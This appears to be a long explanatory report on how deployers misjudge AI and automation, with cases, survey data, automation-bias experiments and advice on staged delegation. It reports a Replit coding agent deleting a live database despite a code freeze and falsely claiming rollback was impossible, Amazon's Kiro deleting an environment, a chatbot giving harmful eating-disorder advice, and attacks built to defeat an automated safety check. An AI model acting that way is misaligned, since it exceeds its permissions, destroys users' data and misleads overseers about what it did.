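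Boeing could also easily tolerate the rework, because it still had mechanics who could finish the fuselages. Tesla had no such backup, so when its battery module line was slow, it built fewer cars.

### What organisations say when they give up

These are all famous cases, and most organisations that give up on an AI system never make the news. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems in a public incident repository, and tried to reach less public cases through an anonymous survey of people who commission, design, build or monitor AI systems. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, and asked them for examples of systems their organisation had dropped and systems it had continued although they thought it should have stopped.

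The survey received 36 complete replies, of which 8 were excluded because they came from people who had not worked on AI systems. The remaining 28 respondents described 12 abandoned systems, 5 that continued against the respondent's judgement, and 23 that the respondent considered justified.

The reasons differed sharply between the two sources. Ethical concerns, such as bias or surveillance, played a part in 81 of the 91 public cases but in only 3 of the 17 survey cases where the organisation stopped or the respondent thought it should have. Development problems, such as poor data or the lack of any way to check the answers, came up in 14 of the 17. Organisational problems and a shortage of resources each came up in 9. (Chappidi and Singh's text and table disagree on some of the counts for the public cases, but not by enough to change this contrast.)

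The difference probably comes from how each source collects its cases. The repository records harm and controversy, so it would miss teams that quietly drop projects because they can't label their data. Anyone who studied only public cases would conclude that organisations give up mainly because of ethics and outside criticism.

Poor performance was given as a reason in only 23 of the 91 public cases, and for only 2 of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey. Misjudged capability may be to blame more often than this suggests, because a team can't easily tell whether a system performs well enough without suitable criteria for success or reliable correct answers to compare it with. Respondents said that 4 of the 12 systems had no defined or suitable criteria and that 4, including one of the same systems, had no reliable set of correct answers.

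The survey is weaker evidence about reversals than about abandonment, because 11 of the 12 systems were dropped before deployment and had not yet taken over anybody's work. The one that had been deployed was a chatbot for public assistance applications. It had attracted few users in its pilot, and the respondent worried about misinformation and people relying on it too much.

The five systems that continued are the most unusual part of the study, because lists of cancelled projects omit such systems. Even Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022), which describes 61 cancelled government projects, leaves them out. One of the five summarised political news, one predicted software bugs, one helped to manage security weaknesses, one extracted details from leases and one detected outbreaks of disease. In the lease case, the respondent had warned the client that the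 system might invent details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

Five systems are too few to show how often organisations ignore such warnings. The respondents may also have been wrong, since the study did not track how the systems turned out. Still, the lease case shows that a deployer can hear about a likely failure before launch and go ahead anyway. Most respondents said their organisation had no particular process for deciding whether to stop.

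### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money that the deployer can't get back whatever it decides, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Suppose a company has spent $50 million on a system and needs another $10 million to finish it. The company should finish only if the completed system would be worth more than $10 million. If it would be worth $12 million, the company should finish even though it will lose $48 million on the project overall. A deployer that keeps paying for a disappointing system may therefore be right to do so.

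Psychologists call it *escalation of commitment* when people continue with a failing plan because of what they have already put into it or said about it. Promoters of a project can exploit this. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) recounts how the film director Elia Kazan understated what a film would cost and started shooting quickly, so that the studio would soon have spent too much to cancel it. A supplier could do the same with a cheap first phase of automation, especially if the deployer lets its experienced staff go during that phase.

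The experimental evidence that personal responsibility makes people persist with failing projects is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw found that people put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists a 2021 attempt in which the 365 participants showed no escalation and invested more in the more promising projects. A second attempt, in 2022, had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility may delay some reversals, but this evidence is too weak to assume that it delayed any particular one.

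### Reputation

Executives may also carry on because other people think better of them for it. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, asked 429 Americans to judge a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of a new product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others read that the executive cut the company's losses. Participants rated the persistent executive higher on integrity and goodwill but saw little difference in ability.

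In a second experiment with 602 people, participants could entrust some of their own money to a person who had faced the same choice. They handed over 29% more on average if that person had persisted. A third experiment suggested that this trust was partly justified, because people who had chosen to persist returned 35% of the money they received, while those who had chosen to stop returned 31%. An executive who abandons a failing system may therefore lose trust even when the decision is right.

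It is less clear whether being watched makes people persist. Dorison and colleagues told some participants that their choice would be visible and others that it would be private, and found no difference. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found that people persisted more when they believed a partner could see their decision, though the researchers had not predicted this. Both studies used small tasks with little at stake, whereas a chief executive who has promised investors a robot factory has far more to lose.

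Roger Smith had a reputation to protect at GM. While the company was building its automated plants, the press called him a visionary, and one magazine named him the best chief executive in America, according to the Tuck School of Business. Admitting in 1985 that the robots had not closed the gap with Japan would have meant giving up the idea that had made him famous.

Musk had also boasted about his robots, yet he admitted the mistake within nine months. Tesla may have made this easier by telling shareholders that the return to manual work was temporary, which let the company reverse its decision while still appearing committed to its plan.

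## Has generative AI been given unsafe tasks before its limits were known?

GM and Tesla mostly hurt their own output when they trusted robots too much. Generative AI produces text and code and can increasingly act on its own, and it is now used for work where a mistake can mislead a patient, weaken a client's appeal or delete a company's records. Critics worry that deployers give it such work first and learn what it can't do from the damage it causes.

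A case confirms this worry if it meets four conditions: the deployer overestimated the system's capability or reliability, it removed or skipped a check as a result, someone was harmed, and the deployer restricted the system only afterwards. Michigan's wrongful fraud findings are the closest precedent, although there is no record of what officials believed about the program. The table applies the same test to the best-known cases involving generative AI.

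| Case | Did the deployer believe too much? | Did it drop a check as a result? | Did harm follow? | Did restrictions come only afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDA, helpline chatbot (2023) | Yes | Partly | Dangerous advice, no known injury | Yes |
| Replit, coding agent (2025) | Yes | No, the check never existed | Lost data, later recovered | Yes |
| Amazon, coding tools (2025–2026) | Unclear | No, but a check was missing | Outages | Yes |
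| Lawyers, invented citations (since 2023) | Usually | Yes | Wasted costs and weakened cases | Sometimes |

### A chatbot that changed after its experts approved it

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that it would close its helpline and replace the workers with a chatbot called Tessa. The announcement came after the helpline's staff voted to form a union, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. NEDA may therefore have had a reason to close the helpline that was unrelated to the chatbot's quality.

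Tessa's designers thought AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders, so they wrote all of the bot's replies in advance, according to Michigan Public (2023). A scripted bot may misunderstand a question, but it can't give advice that nobody wrote. In 2022, however, Cass, the company that supplied the bot, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it.

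NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, all of which can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA at first dismissed an advocate's complaint, then deleted its statement when the evidence supported the advocate, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). It then took the chatbot offline.

If Thompson's account is right, NEDA's belief was accurate only for the bot its experts had designed, not the one answering people. Even a thorough trial before launch can't protect a deployer from later changes by the supplier. NEDA did have a clue that the supplier worked with more than scripts. Gizmodo points to a 2019 paper that described Tess, the chatbot Tessa was based on, as using machine learning.

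Thompson told VentureBeat that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had seen nothing like this before. If none of those users had received a harmful reply, the rule of three would put the rate at no more than about one user in 1,760. But conversations with the scripted version are not evidence that the generative one was safe. If only 300 of those people had used the new feature, the upper limit would be one in 100, and NEDA would have had to read their conversations to know that none included harmful replies. Thompson also said that Cass had reported a surge of unusual traffic, possibly from people attacking the bot. That might explain why the bad advice appeared when it did, but an attacker can't make a scripted bot recommend a diet that isn't in the script.

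The known examples came from people testing Tessa, so they show that its advice was dangerous but not that it made anyone ill. It is also only partly true that NEDA removed a safeguard because it trusted the bot. Closing the helpline would have left users without a person to turn to, but the union vote may explain that decision just as well.

### An instruction is not a lock

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-industry community SaaStr, was testing it in a 12-day experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes, but the agent deleted the live database. It also generated a message that the database couldn't be rolled back to an earlier state, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

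Lemkin, the deployer, mistakenly believed that the agent would obey the freeze. An instruction only makes a forbidden action less likely, whereas a permission setting can make it impossible. As with Tesla's robotic lifters, small risks add up. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in each action, it has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 actions.

The agent's account of the incident does not help identify the cause. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. A language model can generate a confession as easily as any other text, and this one had already been wrong about the rollback.

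Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that Replit also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Software companies routinely keep test data apart from live data because human programmers also delete things by accident. Replit could therefore have seen the danger without learning anything new about the limits of AI, but it released its agent without this precaution. This is good evidence of haste, though neither Replit nor Lemkin removed a check that had been working.

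### Did AI cause Amazon's outages?

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon tool that shows business customers their cloud computing costs went down for 13 hours. Two months later, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary.

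Amazon blamed the outage on someone setting up access wrongly. It said the incident affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

These accounts are compatible, because the outage needed both the excessive access and the choice to delete. But on Amazon's account, if nobody knew that the role was so powerful, nobody had decided that Kiro could be trusted with it, so the outage is weak evidence of what Amazon believed Kiro could do. The outage does show that a check was missing, because Amazon began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems only afterwards.

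Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Testing that would require the number of failures per change with and without AI, and Amazon's statements include neither figure.

The outages on Amazon's shopping site were more serious. In early March 2026 the site had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for the engineers' next meeting listed new uses of generative AI, whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", among the contributing factors. Somebody deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the note before the meeting.

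Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which understates the tool's role. The engineer could have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, but someone who opens an old page may notice its date, which is easier to miss when a summary makes the information look current.

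The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. According to the Ars Technica headline, senior engineers had to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews and written documentation before they changed any of 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial and NDTV's report could both be accurate, because the reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not it involved AI. That also means the reset doesn't show whether Amazon's managers blamed AI.

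Amazon therefore restricted changes after harm in both episodes, and the briefing note is close to an admission that engineers were using AI before anyone had worked out how to check it. This doesn't show that Amazon believed the AI's output needed less review. The company had encouraged its engineers to use these tools, but it could have done so for speed alone.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

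Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and dates. A lawyer can catch this by looking up each case, which takes a few minutes and has always been part of the job. A lawyer who files an invented case has almost certainly skipped that check.

The number of court decisions dealing with such material is rising quickly. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of them. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company.

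About two-fifths of the American decisions in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* involve a lawyer, and most of the rest presumably concern people who represented themselves. The tracker counts 14 decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, so they appeared more than twice as often per day in 2026 as in 2025.

The penalties vary widely. In a Florida case in Charlotin's database, the court decided against sanctions partly because the person had no lawyer and had tried to correct the errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal judge in Delaware imposed sanctions of $3,000 on two lawyers. A lawyer in Oregon faced $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to ComplexDiscovery. In an Alabama case, the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's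 fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

When lawyers file material that AI invented, they risk fines and can also harm their clients and opponents. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal against a murder conviction in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The client has the most to lose from a worthless appeal. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* notes that some lawyers have won despite false citations because they were right on the merits. Even then, the opposing side has to spend time and money searching for cases that don't exist.

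These cases come closer than the others to having all four features, but the technology's limits are now well known. The first prominent American example was in 2023. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, observes that the filings continue despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Some lawyers may still not know about the limits. Others may know and take the risk because they are in a hurry, which is negligence rather than a mistaken belief about AI.

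Specialised products may mislead even lawyers who know that AI can give false information. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Trusting one of these systems is a more understandable mistake than trusting ChatGPT, because they were sold as a remedy for this problem.

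Courts, rather than the lawyers who had delegated the work, imposed most of the restrictions that followed. UNC Law Library mentions new state court rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The number of cases keeps growing, so either the penalties don't deter people much or new users are arriving faster than existing ones learn.

### What a list of failures leaves out

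Charlotin's database counts failures but not the filings for which lawyers used AI without trouble. American courts receive tens of millions of cases a year, so a few hundred decisions about lawyers, even if the number keeps growing, could equally mean that nearly all lawyers check their citations or that judges miss most of the invented ones.

Collections of incidents can contain errors about the failures they record. The OECD's incident monitor relies partly on AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. A researcher who added up harms from such entries would overstate the harm in this case.

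A rough idea of the total exists for AI agents. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined 998,481 actions that its customers' agents had taken, such as running code or sending a message. It judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. If one in a thousand of the irreversible actions had been a disaster, the sample of almost a million actions would contain about eight disasters, enough to fill a news report.

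Anthropic's figures have their own weaknesses, since the company's model, Claude, classified the actions and Anthropic can't see everything its customers do with the results. Some actions that seemed unsupervised may have had a human reviewer later, and some that seemed dangerous were probably tests. Half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo many mistakes, so the share of irreversible actions could be much higher in a hospital.

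### Do doctors notice when the AI is wrong?

Many deployers rely on a person to catch the system's errors, but people can miss them because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Some of the best experiments on the subject come from medicine. Two-thirds of American physicians use language models, according to *First, do NOHARM* (2025).

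In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two equal groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the original advice, while the other saw advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

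Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians given faulty advice also got the main diagnosis right less often, in 76% of cases compared with 91%.

The average understates the effect of faulty advice on physicians who read it. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the errors lowered scores by 28 points in the cases where they appeared. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores were around 40 points lower in the cases with errors.

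But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice but doesn't show that physicians would have done better alone. Also, no hospital would knowingly buy an assistant that was wrong in half of its cases.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a more realistic mixture of good and bad advice. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

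Those totals depend on the assistant's accuracy. When a physician was wrong and the assistant was right, the physician accepted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer 35.4% of the time. If these rates were the same for any assistant, and physicians and assistants made their mistakes independently, an assistant with accuracy *a* would do as much good as harm when 0.292 × *a* × 0.643 = 0.708 × (1 − *a*) × 0.354, which gives *a* ≈ 0.57. A less accurate assistant would do more harm than good on average. The Pakistani trial's advice, with errors in half of the cases, would be below that accuracy.

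Physicians found the assistant's errors harder to resist when its sources seemed to support them. Some physicians had the right answer before they saw the assistant give a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that a source did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the misleading sources at random, so such sources may have appeared mostly on difficult questions, where the physicians were already less sure of themselves. Still, a deployer that relies on citations to keep users alert could be disappointed, as the lawyers with specialised research tools were.

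Doctors may also agree with a wrong answer because they would have made the same mistake anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain handle 260 consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, the doctors could see an AI assistant's suggestions, and in the rest the assistant ran unseen. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it.

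The difference between the two figures attributes about 17 percentage points to the AI's suggestion, and chance could explain even that, so the first figure alone doesn't show that doctors follow more than half of an AI's mistakes. Seeing the assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The study has at least one author affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors who worked without it weren't allowed to look anything up, although they would in a real clinic.

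The most alarming results come from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers got 82.3% right when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. But the researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. People's trust depends on how a system has just performed, so an experimenter can produce too much of it or too little. This may help to explain why the radiologists in the study that Brüll and colleagues cite trusted an AI too little.

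People can also keep a false belief despite contrary evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians an AI system that wrongly sorted fictional patients into those who were very sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The physicians then treated a series of these patients and saw the results. Both groups responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this. A hospital that relies on its doctors to discover a system's faults through use may therefore not find them for a long time.

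Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, so they may have resisted bad advice better than doctors who open the assistant at the start of a visit.

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. *First, do NOHARM* warns that high accuracy can itself make people less likely to spot an error. Even so, fewer errors may get through overall. For example, if a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the share of errors that people catch falls from 60% to 20%, uncaught errors drop from 4% of cases to 1.6%. The people checking the model's output would, however, miss 80% of its errors, up from 40%.

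### How much freedom do people give coding agents?

The experiments tested physicians for an hour or two. Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show what people do over hundreds of sessions. At the time of the study, the agent asked for approval before each action unless users switched this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

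Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have replaced one check with another rather than simply trusting the agent more.

The figures don't show that experienced users are more watchful, though. Suppose that, whatever their experience, people who approve every step interrupt 1% of turns and people who let the agent run without approval interrupt 21%. If the second group grows from 20% to 40% of use, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, as Anthropic found, without anyone becoming more careful. Users who had bad experiences may also have left before their 750th session, leaving those for whom the agent worked well.

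Anthropic thinks many users are too cautious, and calls the gap between what agents can handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This evidence supports the view that some deployers underestimate AI. It comes from a company that earns more when people use its agents for longer, but the internal figures at least measure the agent's results as well as users' trust in it.

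Approval was already failing as a check before it was switched off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they could say no when they had something worth reading.

To find out whether people read approval requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

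People caught only six of the commands that the automated check had let through. Together, the two checks would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Human review would have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point, while interrupting people dozens of times a day. This is a strong argument against treating human approval as protection in itself, and it applies to Amazon's extra reviews as much as to a coder clicking "approve".

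The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic therefore also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and Anthropic examined only flagged sessions. The safety company Apollo Research built attacks specifically to defeat the automated check, which still missed 7% of them after improvements.

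Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team customers in August 2026, after testing the new check against the one it replaced. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, so a deployer with more at stake than a few files would want to repeat the test on its own work. Anthropic still recommends that people review what the agent does when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

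## What does it cost to go back, and how can a deployer find out sooner?

A person can take over from a failing system only if they still know how to do the work. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the practice people need to keep that knowledge, so they are least prepared when the machine fails.

Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants where an operator watches an automatic controller. When an experienced operator changes a setting by hand, the plant moves smoothly to the new level, while a beginner over-corrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controller may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than a normal shift.

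People also forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. Going back to manual operation would then become harder with each year that a system worked well. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

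The paper is an argument based on earlier research and reports no new experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies of automation persisted. Office work should be a milder case, since an accountant who has forgotten a rule can look it up, while a pilot may have seconds to react. But one company's experience suggests that looking things up helps less than expected.

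### Accountants without their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish accounting firm of almost 1,000 people. For years its accountants had used a program to track their clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. These assets lose value over time, and Finnish rules allow a business to record the loss differently in its accounts and its tax return. Someone has to keep track of the difference, because it is hard to trace after a few years. The program did this automatically and also filled in the tax forms.

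In 2015 the company replaced the program with a general accounting system so that everyone would use the same software. The program had not failed, so this was not a case of misjudged capability. But that makes the harm from going back easier to see, because none of the trouble that followed came from the program's mistakes.

Some of the trouble was extra work, since the accountants now had to calculate depreciation in spreadsheets. The more revealing problem was that nobody recorded the difference between the accounts and the tax figures. The accountants hadn't known that the program did this or that anyone needed to, so they would not have thought to look it up in a rule book. One of them said the people planning the new system had left the function out as a "luxury feature". The tax agency and clients eventually asked why the figures didn't match. Reports of how long the problem went unnoticed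 range from several months to a year.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller study based on 25 interviews, explains how skilled people had reached this point. The program was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. They rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations. When the tax agency sent a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the program suggested. Another stopped paying attention during training sessions, reasoning that the program would handle any new rule.

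The company had seen some risk in this and had made one accountant responsible for learning new rules and teaching the others. That accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. One of the remaining accountants had known the work well but had forgotten parts of it. Another had joined around the time the program arrived and had never fully learned to do the work without it, as Bainbridge had feared would happen to later operators.

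To recover, the company first had to call in consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. The accountants then retrained themselves by comparing their new calculations with old client records, which they could still open in the program, and by copying its tax form into a spreadsheet to work out its logic. Managers made training compulsory, and the team wrote manuals. The accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch. By then the company was also trying again to automate the more repetitive steps, now with people who understood them.

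Only three of the employees in the 2018 paper had worked with both systems, and both papers rely mostly on people's memories, so they can't show exactly how much skill the employees had lost. The company was also fortunate, because a deployer that deletes a withdrawn system's records, or whose supplier has gone out of business, would find it much harder to reconstruct what the system had been doing.

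### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes six kinds of damage that can outlast an AI system: lost skill, lost trust in the organisation, unclear responsibility for repairs, false records, work routines that still assume the system is there, and harm to people that nobody has put right.

Frimpong's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning program to flag possibly fraudulent benefit applications, and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the administration had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021. Official reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation, two years after the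 program was last used.

The case is good evidence for three of the six kinds of damage: unrepaired harm, lost trust and unclear responsibility. It is weaker evidence that AI caused them. The committee found that the administration's own conduct had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and such conduct can ruin families even without a program. Frimpong also cites more than 1,600 cases in which youth-protection services removed children from affected families, and treats these as a result of the financial harm. To estimate how many removals the scandal caused, researchers would need to compare that figure with removals among similar families who were not accused.

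The evidence for the other three kinds is thinner. For lost skill, Frimpong relies on earlier research, including Bainbridge and the Finnish accounting study. The claims about false records and leftover routines are mostly conjecture. They are plausible, because a risk score that someone copies into a client's file stays there after the program is gone. But Frimpong illustrates leftover routines with a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and dropped because it penalised women's applications, and concedes that no independent account shows whether the tool affected how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants afterwards.

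Frimpong proposes an untested procedure for withdrawing a system. It includes preserving the system's outputs and logs, checking the records it altered, testing whether staff can still do the work, and naming someone responsible for the remaining harm. Frimpong also sees that organisations would avoid the procedure because following it would produce the evidence most likely to count against them in court. Buyers or regulators would therefore need to insist on it, and organisations that report their failures honestly would need some legal protection.

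One of Frimpong's questions, whether the staff could do the task competently today without the system, is useful well before a deployer withdraws it. The Finnish company could have tested this in any year the program was working by having each accountant prepare one client's report by hand.

### What replaced workers want before they return

A deployer may try to recover lost skills by rehiring the people who had them. Hong reports that workers in SHL's survey who said their employer had invited them back named terms that included a substantial pay rise (51%), written guarantees of job security (42%), and openness about how the employer would use AI in their job (40%). About 30% of American workers wanted an apology or some acknowledgement from the company's leaders, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026).

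The terms come from only about 326 people. Many of them may have been describing what they would ask for rather than what they had negotiated, since SHL's count of replaced workers is implausibly high.

Even a modest pay rise for returning staff can use up what short-lived layoffs saved. Suppose a company lays off 100 people who each earn $80,000 a year, gives them three months' severance pay, and rehires them all after six months with a 15% rise. It saves $4 million in wages and pays $2 million in severance, for a net saving of $2 million. The rise adds $1.2 million a year to wages, so the saving is gone 20 months after they return. This leaves out the cost of the AI and of any mistakes it made.

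Employers don't have to agree to such terms. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* cites Forrester's view that the jobs come back offshore or at much lower wages, so workers bear the cost of the employer's mistake. A cheaper replacement may be enough if the company only needs more staff, but won't help much if it needs somebody who knows why the old process worked. The need for that knowledge was the most common reason American managers gave Robert Half for reinstating jobs.

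Brooks Holtom of Georgetown University suggested to Bussewitz that workers who do have a choice ask for a renewable one-year contract, with a payment if the employer ends it early. Such a clause would also give the employer a reason to test its next system more carefully, because being wrong would cost it more.

### Finding out before people leave

Most of these costs begin when a deployer stops using people for the work, so the deployer loses least by discovering a system's limits before then. In *staged delegation*, the deployer gives a system more work or less supervision only after it passes a test at the previous stage. An AI might first run in the background, then suggest answers to staff, and only later act alone on routine cases.

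During the unseen stage, the system and the staff receive the same real cases, but only the staff's decisions count. A reviewer then examines the cases where they differ. Suppose 10,000 cases each need a yes or no, staff get 4% wrong, the system gets 6% wrong, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 950 cases. By checking only those, the reviewer will find 576 of the system's 600 errors. But if the staff and the system both get the same 300 cases wrong, the reviewer will find only half of the system's errors, so it is worth checking a random sample of the cases where they agree too.

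Staff should not see the system's answer before they give their own, or they may copy it. The Spanish trial with family doctors hid the assistant's answers in this way in some consultations. Live cases add up quickly, which matters because even a trial of *n* cases with no failures can't rule out a failure rate of about 3/*n*.

A trial that customers don't see can't show how they will react to a machine, or how closely staff will check it once they are used to it. Running the old and new processes side by side also doesn't force anyone to choose between them. Boeing kept its old production line going beside the robots and still took about four years to give up on them.

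Workloads also change for reasons unrelated to the system. To account for this, the deployer can choose some teams, branches or cases at random and leave them on the old process as a comparison group. Suppose calls rise by 3% at branches with a new voice bot and by 8% at branches without one. A manager who looked only at the first group would conclude that the bot had failed, although it had probably prevented a further rise of about five percentage points.

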